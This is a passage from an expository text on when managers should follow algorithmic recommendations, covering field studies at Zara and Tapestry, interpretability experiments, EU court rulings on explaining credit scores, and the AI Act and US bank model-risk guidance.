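Starting with the spring-summer sale of 2011, Zara showed managers on screen their own *Y* so far for every product group. A year later, it added a reference point, the same manager's *Y* for the same group and week of the previous year's sale. In 2011, a manager who saw a *Y* of 30% had little way of knowing whether it was good. In 2012, she could compare her current *Y* with the figure at the same stage a year earlier, say 27%.

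Showing *Y* alone had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the tool. After Zara added the reference point, their adherence rate rose by about 9.5 percentage points from the original 46.4%. The rate changed little among managers of company-owned stores. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*, these managers had already begun to take *Y* into account before it appeared on the screen.

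The rise was largest among the franchise managers who had followed the tool least. The lowest quarter rose by 15.3 points and the next by 5.5, while the third did not change and the highest fell by 4.7. Some of this convergence might have happened anyway, because people who score unusually low or high in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next.

The estimate of 9.5 points comes from difference-in-differences, the method also used in the pilot. It compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period, so anything affecting both equally cancels out. Suppose franchise managers went from following 46% of recommendations to 58%, while managers of company-owned stores went from 61% to 63%. The estimated effect would be 12 minus 2, or 10 points.

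This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new screen. Zara did not assign the change at random. The managers of company-owned stores were also not a true control group, because they had helped design the screen and saw it too. The comparison understates the screen's effect on franchises if the screen also made company-store managers follow the tool more, and overstates it if franchise managers were catching up for some other reason.

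Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found no similar jump in the spring-summer sale of 2013, when Zara changed nothing, so the rise was probably not seasonal. The result also held when they included only countries that already used the tool before the change. They then compared each franchise country with a weighted mix of company-owned countries, chosen to resemble it as closely as possible before the change. The estimated rise fell to 3.9 points but remained statistically significant. The match was poor, because in 2010 the average franchise manager followed the tool less than the managers of any company-owned country did. The researchers do not claim that their estimates are causal. The reference point probably helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

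### Following the tool more or judging it better

Zara wanted managers to follow the tool more often because it expected this to raise revenue. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who deviated from the tool more often brought in less revenue, and *Y* was higher overall in 2013 than in 2010. Neither fact shows that following the tool caused the gain. Managers overrode it less when stock was selling quickly, so a country with strong demand could have both fewer overrides and a higher *Y* even if overrides did no harm. The pilot is better evidence because it had a comparison group.

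Managers can also follow the tool more often without getting better at judging when to trust it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses two measures that would show the difference. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of right ones that she does not switch to. Suppose a manager sees 100 recommendations, each different from the price she first had in mind. The tool's price would earn more than hers in 80 cases and less in 20. She follows 46 recommendations at first and 56 after a change to the screen.

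| | Before | After, if she drops 10 bad overrides | After, if she drops 10 good overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 46 | 56 | 56 |
| Over-reliance | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Under-reliance | 40 of 80 (50%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |

Adherence rises by ten points in both cases, but her decisions improve only in the first. Because of the selective labels problem, Zara cannot distinguish the two cases from its records. It could do so by blocking a random share of overrides, as Zalando did.

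Some indirect evidence suggests that franchise managers dropped bad overrides. After Zara added the reference point, they became about 21 percentage points less likely to cut a price that the tool had advised leaving alone. In 2010 at least half of the tool's recommendations were to leave the price alone, so this change could account for the whole rise in adherence. The old rule encouraged such cuts, and the pilot suggests that the old way of pricing lost money on average. The managers therefore seem to have stopped making a particular mistake, though some of the cuts they gave up may have been good ones.

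After both changes, managers still followed fewer than 70% of the recommendations on average. Whether that is too few depends on how often they had information the tool lacked, such as a local trend or a special day. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think such cases are rare, but they did not count them.

The reference point also could not show a manager whether the tool made better markdown decisions than she did. It compared her results with the previous year's, and a higher *Y* might have come from a more popular collection. IESE Insight suggests showing managers the forecast results of different choices side by side, which would make the comparison more direct. Managers would still need actual results to check whether those forecasts were accurate.

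Neither change explained how the tool forecast demand or searched for prices. Managers learned what it was designed to maximise and how well they were doing by that measure. In Lee and See's terms, they got information about purpose and performance but not about process. That was apparently enough to change how some of them set prices. It remains unclear whether they would have followed a tool more if they could see how it worked. Another retailer tested that question on its stock allocators.

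## Stock allocators given a transparent model and an opaque one

The American fashion company Tapestry gave its stock allocators recommendations from two models, and they accepted more from the one they could not check by hand. Zara's managers never learned how their markdown tool forecast demand, yet some of them came to follow it more often. Both cases bear on the common objection that managers should not rely on what they cannot understand. If that objection is right, a firm should prefer a model its staff can check, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

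### Whether a manager has to understand the model

Understanding a model is useful partly because it helps people find errors. Suppose a program forecasts sales of 900 umbrellas at a shop that normally sells 90. A manager who can follow the calculation may see that someone entered the rainfall in millimetres where the formula expects centimetres. If she couldn't follow it, she would see only a strange number, and she might not notice anything wrong if the mistake had produced a forecast of 120 instead.

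Managers also have to answer for their decisions. A manager who closes a shop on a program's advice owes the staff an explanation, and "the program recommended it" leaves out the reasons. A post-hoc explanation may not give the program's actual reasons, and the same is true of a chatbot's account of its own reasoning.

Perhaps the best argument for a transparent model is that it can help a manager predict when the model will fail. A good record comes from past conditions, and conditions change. A manager who knows that a sales model assumes Sunday opening can predict that it will fail when the law on Sunday trading changes, while one who knows only that it has been right nine times in ten will find out after it starts making mistakes.

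The opposing view is that good test results alone can justify relying on an opaque model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists discovered how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it worked. Firms also rely on experienced buyers who cannot say how they recognise a product that will sell. The usual alternative to an opaque model is a person's judgement, which is also hard to inspect.

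How much this disagreement matters depends partly on how much accuracy is lost by choosing a model people can understand. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) distinguish interpretable models from black boxes with explanations attached. They call the explanations "fool's gold" and accept that an interpretable model may be less accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard describe a similar dispute in medicine, where people first responded to black boxes by demanding explainable AI, and several authors then replied that it would probably reduce accuracy. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, cite evidence that simple, transparent models can be as accurate as complex ones. In Boston, too, the complex algorithm for choosing restaurants to inspect was barely better than an average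 of past violations.

A transparent model that is less accurate than a black box can make up the difference only if seeing how it works improves the manager's overrides. Suppose the transparent model is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the black box in 84. The manager always follows the black box, but seeing how the transparent model works leads her to override it in 10 cases. If the model was wrong in 7 of those, she corrects 7 answers and spoils 3, which brings the total to 84, matching the black box. If it was wrong in only 4, she ends up with 78. Transparency therefore does harm if it merely makes her more willing to override.

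### Three weeks of sales or sixteen

Tapestry owns Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. Its allocators decide which products to send to each store and how many. A store that gets too few handbags loses sales, while one that gets too many holds bags that customers are asking for in another store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at the company that compared two models for helping with these decisions. Brown's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, describes the models.

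For half of the decisions, the allocators received recommendations from a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales. Such an average multiplies each week's sales by a weight and adds up the results. Say that the weights are 0.5 for last week, 0.3 for the week before and 0.2 for the week before that (these are invented for illustration). A store sold 10 handbags last week, 4 the week before and 3 the week before that. The forecast for next week is

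0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.8,

or about seven bags.

An allocator who expected to send four can see where the difference comes from, because last week's sales account for 5 of the 6.8. If she knows that one customer bought six bags as presents for her staff, she can replace the 10 with a 4, and the forecast drops to 3.8. She can also spot when a stockout makes the forecast too low. If the store sold six bags in each of the two earlier weeks and none last week because it had run out, the formula predicts sales of three, although six customers a week want the bag. In both cases, transparency helps her make a good override.

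For the other half of the decisions, a machine-learning model made the recommendations. It used 16 weeks of data, along with information such as promotions and holidays, and found patterns in the data instead of following a rule someone had written. Allocators could see how many bags it recommended but could not redo the calculation.

Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' initial judgements, so acceptance is more informative here than at Zara, where some managers may have agreed with the tool by coincidence. The allocators accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often than those of the weighted average. Where the two models performed about equally well, allocators' decisions with the weighted average led to more frequent stockouts, fewer units sold and lower revenue. If the comparison included other cases, the machine-learning model's better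 results might only show that a model with more data makes better forecasts.

DeStefano and colleagues found this pattern when allocators felt very unsure what would sell. It may not hold for products with steady demand, where an allocator's own forecast would seldom be far from a three-week average.

### Troubleshooting a number

To find out why allocators had treated the models so differently, the researchers conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision-makers, two managers and two developers of the algorithms. When the weighted average produced a surprising number, allocators tried to work out the reasoning behind it. They often came up with a story connecting the inputs to the output, and overruled the recommendation because of that story. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, meaning that people reject an interpretable algorithm's recommendation because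 they mistakenly believe they understand the complex processes involved.

In the handbag example, the allocator can see how the formula turns three sales figures into a forecast. To decide whether to change the forecast, she needs to know why the store sold ten bags last week, which the formula doesn't show. If she has heard about the customer who bought six presents, she has private information. If she sees the 10 and supposes there were tourists in town, she is only guessing, but the guess may feel just as convincing because the arithmetic around it is correct.

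She will also have many chances to guess. Suppose that a store's demand stays constant at an average of five bags a week, with customers arriving independently of one another. By chance alone, the store will sell two or fewer bags, or eight or more, in about one week out of four. If the allocator looks at three weeks of sales, the chance that at least one is that unusual is almost 60%. So most times she inspects the formula, she will find a week that seems to need explaining, even though demand hasn't changed.

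Forecasting experiments have found that people do explain such weeks. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews research on "noise modeling", the tendency to see patterns in random fluctuations and project them into the future. In one study it covers, MBA and PhD students detected real changes in a series more slowly than a simple statistical method did, and they also extrapolated from random noise. Allocators know much more about shops than those students did about an artificial series, but knowing more also makes it easier to think of a plausible explanation for a random fluctuation.

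### Peers who had helped to build the model

The interviews suggested another reason for the difference. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. People who are unsure often follow others who seem to know more, which psychologists call social proof. Allocators who could not check the model's reasoning could still be reassured that colleagues with similar experience had checked its results.

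The headline finding is that people accept more advice from an algorithm they cannot understand, but opacity alone may not explain the result. The opaque machine-learning model also had the backing of peers, which the transparent weighted average apparently lacked. Brown quotes the researchers as attributing the higher acceptance to peer involvement combined with the inability to question the model. But to show that the combination matters, they would also need to test an opaque model without peer involvement and a transparent model with it.

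The table uses invented acceptance rates of 50% for the weighted average and 70% for the machine-learning model. All four rows fit both rates equally well.

| What drives acceptance | Transparent, no peers (observed) | Opaque, no peers (not observed) | Transparent, peers (not observed) | Opaque, peers (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only opacity | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Only peers | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
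| Only the combination | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Peers help, opacity hurts | 50% | 40% | 80% | 70% |

These rows imply opposite policies for a firm. If only opacity matters, the firm could raise acceptance by hiding the formula. If peers help and opacity hurts, it should involve experienced allocators and show everyone how the model works. The interviews suggest that both opacity and peers matter, since allocators described troubleshooting the average as well as trusting their colleagues. But interviews with ten decision-makers cannot show how much each contributed, and people may not know why they rejected a recommendation.

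The models also differed in their inputs. The weighted average did not account for holidays, so an allocator who overruled it in the week before Mother's Day may have been correcting an omission she could see. The poorer results suggest that any helpful overrides were too few to make up for the harmful ones. At the car-parts chain, overrides lost money on average but raised profits on new products.

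Allocators may also have thought that a three-week average was too crude. *The risk of algorithm transparency* reports laboratory experiments in which participants received identical advice from algorithms that differed in transparency and complexity. Revealing an algorithm that people considered too simple severely reduced their use of its advice, but revealing one that they considered too complex had no significant effect. If Tapestry's allocators reacted the same way, the formula's apparent simplicity put them off, and showing them how a more complex model worked might not have reduced their use of its recommendations.

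### The same predictions with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided these complications by showing everyone the same predictions and changing only how they presented the model. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression model. The model multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results, much like the weighted average at Tapestry.

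In the first experiment, some of the 1,250 participants saw the number by which the model multiplied each feature, and others saw only its prediction. For some participants the model used two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area), and for others it used eight. The two versions made the same rounded predictions for every apartment. Another group had no model. Participants practiced on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then saw twelve more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

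People who saw how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions, so transparency helped them understand it. But transparency did not make them follow the model significantly more closely, even though the model was more accurate than they were and relying on it more would have helped them.

The last two apartments were a test of whether people could catch the model's errors. They had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. People who saw the formula could see how much of the predicted price came from the bathrooms, yet they corrected these predictions less than people who saw only the black box. This is the opposite of what we would expect if transparency helped people detect errors, and it happened again in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

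The later experiments point to information overload as the cause. People were apparently too busy with the formula to notice an apartment's unusual layout. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings were better at correcting its mistakes than those in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note about the unusual layout, and among them the difference between the transparent model and the black box essentially disappeared.

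The warning about unusual cases is useful because a firm can give it with any model, including a black box. A program only has to compare the new case with the cases in its data. Asking people for their own estimate first also seems to help, because it makes them look at the apartment before the model.

When only the model's presentation differed, opacity did not lead people to follow typical predictions noticeably more. This makes it somewhat more likely that peers, or the extra data in the machine-learning model, caused much of the difference in acceptance at Tapestry. But the participants were lay people recruited online for a flat $2.50. Unlike experienced allocators, they had little reason to dispute a formula and few stories to tell about what it predicted. The evidence that transparency makes errors harder to detect also comes only from people who had used the model for about twenty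 New York apartments. Someone who works with the same formula for a year may stop finding it distracting.

### Showing the parts of a forecast

Transparency can reduce bad overrides if it shows people that the model already includes what they were about to add. Feddersen tested this with sales data from Walmart. Participants recruited online adjusted sales forecasts on one of three screens. The plain screen showed only the forecast. The transparent screen also split it into a trend level, a weekly cycle, a yearly cycle and the effect of events. The third screen showed these components and let participants change each one separately.

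Suppose the forecast for a Saturday in December is 140 boxes of biscuits. On the plain screen, a manager may think that Saturdays are busy and raise it to 170. On the transparent screen, she can see that the 140 is a level of 100, plus 30 for Saturday, plus 20 for December, minus 10 for a local event. She has no reason to add another 30 for Saturday, a mistake that Feddersen's review calls double counting.

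Feddersen's transparent screen reduced harmful adjustment and made the adjustments less erratic, but at Tapestry, allocators overruled the transparent model more often. This may be partly because Feddersen's components showed people what the forecast had already taken into account, whereas Tapestry's allocators could see how much a three-week average left out.

Participants who could change the components made the most harmful adjustments overall, and their adjustments varied widely, possibly because they had more chances to make errors. If a person's changes to four components each contain an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 boxes, the error in the total has a standard deviation of 20. Merchants in the 2025 study of a spare-parts chain raised profits on average by correcting the demand forecast, rather than vetoing the tool's decisions as buyers had in the earlier car-parts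 trial. But the merchants had only one number to change and knew something about demand. Feddersen's online participants did not have that knowledge, so their results do not show that an experienced planner should never change a component.

Participants were most satisfied with the plain screen, and some of their responses suggested that transparency without training can overwhelm people. A firm that chose its software by user satisfaction would have picked the plain screen, which led to more harmful changes than the transparent version.

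### How much explanation is enough

In *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking*, Pinzger (2025) varied how much explanation of the algorithm participants received. Participants played the chief executive of a toy company and forecast demand for a new product. A product manager predicted 70,000 units and a data scientist's algorithm predicted 50,000. Participants chose a final figure and then reported how much weight they had given each adviser, with the weights totalling 100%.

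In the first experiment, some participants learned how the algorithm worked, including that it classified social media posts and news articles as positive or negative. They also learned how its developer had used one set of data to build it and another to check it. These participants gave the algorithm an average weight of 56.8%, compared with 55.7% among those who had learned almost nothing about it, a difference well within what chance could produce.

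The second experiment had 90 participants, four forecasts each and three levels of detail.

| Information about the algorithm | Reported weight on its forecast | Weight implied by the final figures |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 47.2% | 47.5% |
| Short description | 59.9% | 58.9% |
| Long description with examples and repetition | 58.5% | 59.1% |

The right-hand column is calculated like the weight of advice, but starts from the product manager's forecast instead of the participant's own first estimate. For example, a final figure of 55,000 gives a weight of 75%.

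A short description raised reliance by about 12 percentage points, and the longer one raised it no further. Pinzger suggests that reliance may start to fall once people receive too much information, but the small drop in reported weight was not statistically significant, and the weights implied by people's decisions did not drop at all. Even the initial rise needs another test, because each group had only about 30 people and there was no effect in the first experiment.

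The experiment shows that an explanation can increase reliance, but it cannot show whether reliance should increase, because the toy company was fictional and there was no true demand figure. In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that people who merely believe they could look up an explanation feel that they understand the algorithm, even if they never read it. This false sense of understanding can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. At Tapestry, a false sense of understanding led allocators to reject good advice instead. Which mistake people make may depend on whether they already agree with the recommendation.

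### The mechanism, the record and the conditions

The claim that managers should understand what they rely on conflates three kinds of understanding. A manager can understand the model's mechanism, which is how it turns inputs into a recommendation. She can understand its track record, which is how often it has been right on new cases, compared with whatever she would otherwise have done. She can also understand the conditions under which that record holds, such as the kinds of product, store and season it covers.

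Tapestry's allocators understood very well how the weighted average worked, but they seem to have had no record of their own overrides, which would have shown them that their corrections made matters worse on average. They had some second-hand evidence of how well the machine-learning model performed, because colleagues had tested it. That is a fair reason to rely on the model only if the colleagues compared its recommendations with actual sales, rather than just sitting in on the meetings.

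A model's overall accuracy can mislead managers who ignore the mix of decisions behind it. Suppose a model is right for 95% of decisions about ordinary stores and 70% of decisions about stores in tourist areas. If 80 of every 100 decisions concern ordinary stores, its overall accuracy is 90%. The company then expands in tourist areas until they account for 60 of every 100 decisions, and overall accuracy falls to 80% without any change in the model. A manager who knew the two separate figures, rather than only the average, could have predicted the fall without knowing how the model works.

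A manager can learn a lot about the conditions without knowing how the model works internally. She can ask which data the model uses, which period and stores the developers tested it on, and where it did worst. An allocator could tell from the list of inputs alone that Tapestry's machine-learning model took account of holidays and that the weighted average did not.

Knowing how a model works is most valuable when conditions change in a way that its track record does not cover. Detecting such a change from errors alone is slow. If a model's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, a manager who reviews 20 outcomes can expect four errors instead of two. But she would see four or more errors about 13% of the time even if nothing had changed, so four errors are weak evidence of a change. With 200 outcomes, she would expect 40 errors instead of 20, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.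 An allocator who makes hundreds of decisions a month can collect that many outcomes quickly, but an executive who makes two acquisitions a year cannot, so she has a much stronger reason to insist on a model whose assumptions she can examine.

A manager who has to answer for her decisions does not always need to know how the model works, either. She can defend her choice of a stocking model by showing that it did better than the old method in stores like hers, and that she checks whether it still does. That is enough for a superior who asks why she uses the model, but it would not explain a particular decision to the person affected by it. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know why he was turned down, and the law often requires the lender to tell him.

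## Credit scores and the legal duty to explain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often gives a rejected loan applicant the right to an explanation. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have settled much of what that explanation must contain. The CJEU interprets EU law at the request of national courts, which then decide the disputes.

### When the score counts as the decision

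SCHUFA, a private German company, sells credit scores. It uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A woman whom the court papers call OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors it used and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

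The dispute was about that last claim. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that the article covers refusals of credit or that SCHUFA's software produces scores automatically. But if only the bank makes a decision, SCHUFA does not have to explain its calculation to OQ. The bank cannot explain it either, because lenders generally do not know how an agency calculates a score.

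The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan when the score is too low. The CJEU considered this sufficient reliance, in effect treating the banks as having delegated the decision.

The CJEU gave no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. The ruling concerns people with low scores, so a firm that wants to check its own practice has to count how often it refuses them. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan and 200 of them have a low score. The bank refuses 196 of those 200, or 98%. It also refuses 240 of the other 800, for reasons such as a low income. Across all 1,000 applications, its decisions match the score in only 756 cases, which makes its staff seem to use a good deal of judgement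 even though they refuse almost everyone with a low score.

Article 22 also prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. The German court seriously doubted that German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, because that law regulated only how firms use a score, not how an agency produces one.

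The ruling could also encourage lenders to make bad overrides. A bank might tell its staff to approve more people with low scores so that it no longer draws strongly on the score. If a loan earns €500 when the borrower repays and loses €4,500 when he doesn't, the bank profits on average only if his chance of repaying exceeds 90%. Staff who know something relevant that the score leaves out may find low-scoring applicants who meet that threshold, but staff who approve low scores just to show independence will usually lose the bank money.

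### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically and found her credit standing too weak. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her any more.

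The agency lost in court in 2019. It had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, and the court found that this didn't let her understand how it had arrived at her score. She still got no better explanation, because the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, thought the agency had already done enough.

When CK challenged the city, a second court noticed that the information the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her for poor credit standing. The court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different entries count the same. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same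 rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets a different standard. A person in CK's position has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and a company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which data the company used and how it used them. Otherwise, she could hardly contest the decision.

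The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose an agency gives 30 points for a clean payment record, 20 for two years at the same address and 10 for being over 30, and a phone company requires 50 points. A 26-year-old who pays her bills but moved last year gets 30 points. The agency could tell her that it used her payment record, address history and age, and that two years at her address would have brought her up to 50.

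An agency can also produce this kind of explanation for a black box by changing one entry, running the model again and seeing whether the result changes. The law therefore does not force the agency to replace the black box with an interpretable model. But the explanation has to describe what the company actually did. A plausible account from a simpler model that imitates the black box may not meet that requirement, so it is safer to test the model that produced the score.

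Such tests can still leave out an important factor. If the applicant in the example had been over 30, she would have had 40 points and still been refused. A list of single changes that would have got her the contract would therefore not include age, although it counted against her. She can object to the use of her age only if the agency tells her about it separately.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the company may withhold from the customer. Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

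### Oversight under the EU AI Act

These rights cover decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 22 may not apply if a loan officer seriously weighs a score against other evidence. The EU's 2024 AI Act covers some of these cases through its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness.

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output in a particular case, and stop the system. The article doesn't require them to follow every step of the calculation.

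A provider can satisfy part of this with a button that lets the loan officer reject a recommendation. Knowing when to reject one is much harder, as most of the bail judges showed. General warnings about automation bias may not help much. A lender could instead flag each applicant whose circumstances are rare in the model's data, much as a note flagged unusual layouts in the apartment-pricing experiments.

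Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision that a firm based on the output of a high-risk system, such as a credit-scoring model, can ask the firm for a clear explanation. The firm must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law does not already provide it. It applies even if a human made the final decision. A lender that buys its scores will need enough information from the agency to give this explanation.

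The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment known as the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and covers credit assessment. Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, says the requirements will apply to stand-alone systems, including credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

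Article 14 is one of the postponed requirements. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so the new dates alone do not determine when people can start to use it. The GDPR rights in the two rulings already apply, so lenders should not wait until 2027 to prepare their explanations.

### Effective challenge in American banks

American bank supervisors have concentrated on the harm that a bad model can do to the bank. For 15 years their main text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance deals with losses from models that are wrong and from sound models used for the wrong purpose. Rejected applicants can get reasons under a separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

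Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. These reviewers need incentives, competence and influence. An analyst whose bonus depends on launching the model has little incentive to find faults in it. A lawyer who has never studied statistics may lack the competence, and a junior analyst whose report nobody has to answer lacks influence.

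The bank's own managers are useful critics, but the 2011 guidance warns that their criticism tends to be one-sided. A branch manager whose pay depends on how much she lends will complain when the model refuses a customer who seems reliable, but she has no reason to complain when it approves one who seems risky. If the developers hear only from managers like her, they will make the model more lenient even if it already approves too many people. The bank therefore also needs criticism from people outside the business line that uses the model.

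Effective challenge affects every later decision because it changes the model, whereas an override changes only one decision. If loan officers keep overruling a score for the same good reason, the bank should take that reason to the developers instead of relying on each officer to remember it.

On 17 April 2026, the supervisors replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge by people with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. But it is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's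 *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The new guidance does not require banks to use interpretable models. According to the guidance, examining a model's theory is not always practical, and a bank may do better to compare the model with others or use measures of interpretability. The guidance also recommends comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes. In lending, a bank can make that comparison only for applicants it approved (the selective labels problem), so good results among its borrowers can hide many wrong refusals.

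A bank that buys a model may not receive its code or data. The guidance still expects the bank to understand the model's design and performance and to keep monitoring the results. A manager can reasonably ask for about this much with any black box. But the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The accounting firm KPMG reports that the supervisors plan to ask for information about such systems, but for now banks have to work out their own controls.

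### What one retailer would lose with an understandable rule

A firm could avoid many of the difficulties of explaining a black box by using a rule that anyone can follow. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, measured what such a rule would cost a retailer of durable goods. The retailer had run a randomised trial of a mailed $10-off promotion, with data on 176,961 households and their purchases in December 2003. Zhang looked for the best rule for choosing whom to mail, provided a sales representative could state it in one sentence.

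The sentence consists of yes-or-no clauses joined by "and", "or" or "one but not both", and any clause can have a "not" in front of it. Some facts, such as being a new customer, are already yes-or-no. Zhang divided amounts of money into zero, low and high. For example, 97% of households had spent nothing in past Novembers, and the rest counted as high if they spent more than their median of $129.99. Zhang usually allows at most five clauses, because people find longer sentences hard to follow in conversation.

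The random mailing makes it possible to estimate the profit from a rule that the retailer never used. For each household that happened to get the treatment the rule prescribes, we take the profit and divide it by the chance of getting that treatment:

estimated total profit = sum of (profit ÷ chance of the prescribed treatment), over the households that received it.

Suppose each of four households had a 50% chance of getting the mailing. A rule would send it to Anna and Ben but not to Carla and David. The actual mailing went to Anna and Carla, so only Anna and David were treated as the rule prescribes. If the retailer earned $30 from Anna, after the cost of the discount, and $10 from David, the estimate for all four under the rule is 30/0.5 + 10/0.5 = $80, or $20 each. With four households the estimate would mostly reflect luck, but with many thousands it is informative.

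The next step is to find the sentence with the highest estimated profit. With *k* possible clauses and a sentence of *n* clauses, the number of candidates is

3^(*n* − 1) × (2*k*)^*n*.

Fifty facts about each customer, with three clauses for each fact, give 150 clauses and 243 million possible three-clause sentences. Zhang therefore also uses a shortcut. A program finds the best single clause, then the best second clause to add to it, then the best third. In this example it tests only 300 + 900 + 900 = 2,100 candidates. The shortcut may miss the best sentence, because two clauses can work well together even if neither is good alone.

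The resulting three-clause rule sends the promotion to people who spent heavily at Christmas but not in spring, and to people who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. It earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than the best black box and 38 cents more than mailing everyone.

These figures imply profits of about $3.07 per customer with the black box, $2.84 with the one-sentence rule and $2.46 with no selection. Choosing whom to mail therefore added about 61 cents with the black box and 38 cents with the rule. Using the understandable rule instead of the black box cut total profit by only 7.5%, because most of the profit did not depend on targeting, but it cut the profit that targeting added by more than a third.

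Zhang also shows that a firm should search for the sentence directly in the data, because building a black box first and then finding a sentence that imitates it earns less. A sentence can match the black box for most customers and still differ for the few whose response to the promotion matters most.

The 7.5% is not the cost of complying with the GDPR, because Zhang requires the sentence to be the complete rule, whereas the CJEU wants an intelligible account of the procedure and allows the company to keep a complex model. Article 22 also covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and missing a $10 discount would seldom have such an effect. Zhang calculates that a retailer with ten million customers would lose $2.3 million a month by switching to the sentence, compared with an expected fine of $2 million (a 10% chance of a $20 million fine), and might therefore choose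 to break the law. The retailer would face that choice only if the law required such a sentence, and the 2025 ruling gives little reason to think it does.

The figure doesn't carry over to other tasks either. How much a simple rule loses depends on how many facts matter and how they combine. For Boston's restaurant inspections, a simple rule would have done almost as well, but nobody could write a three-clause rule for recognising a forged signature from a photograph. The stakes also differ. If a simpler lending rule let through one more defaulter per 100 applicants, at a loss of €4,500 each, it would cost €45 per applicant.

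A lender would also find it harder to measure the cost of using an understandable rule. The retailer could send discounts at random, but few banks would be willing to grant loans that way. Without random approvals, the selective labels problem returns, and the lender has to estimate the cost from its own decisions.

### Different explanations for different people

The manager who uses a score, the person it affects and the auditor who checks it need different information. The table uses the example of a phone company that buys credit scores from an agency.

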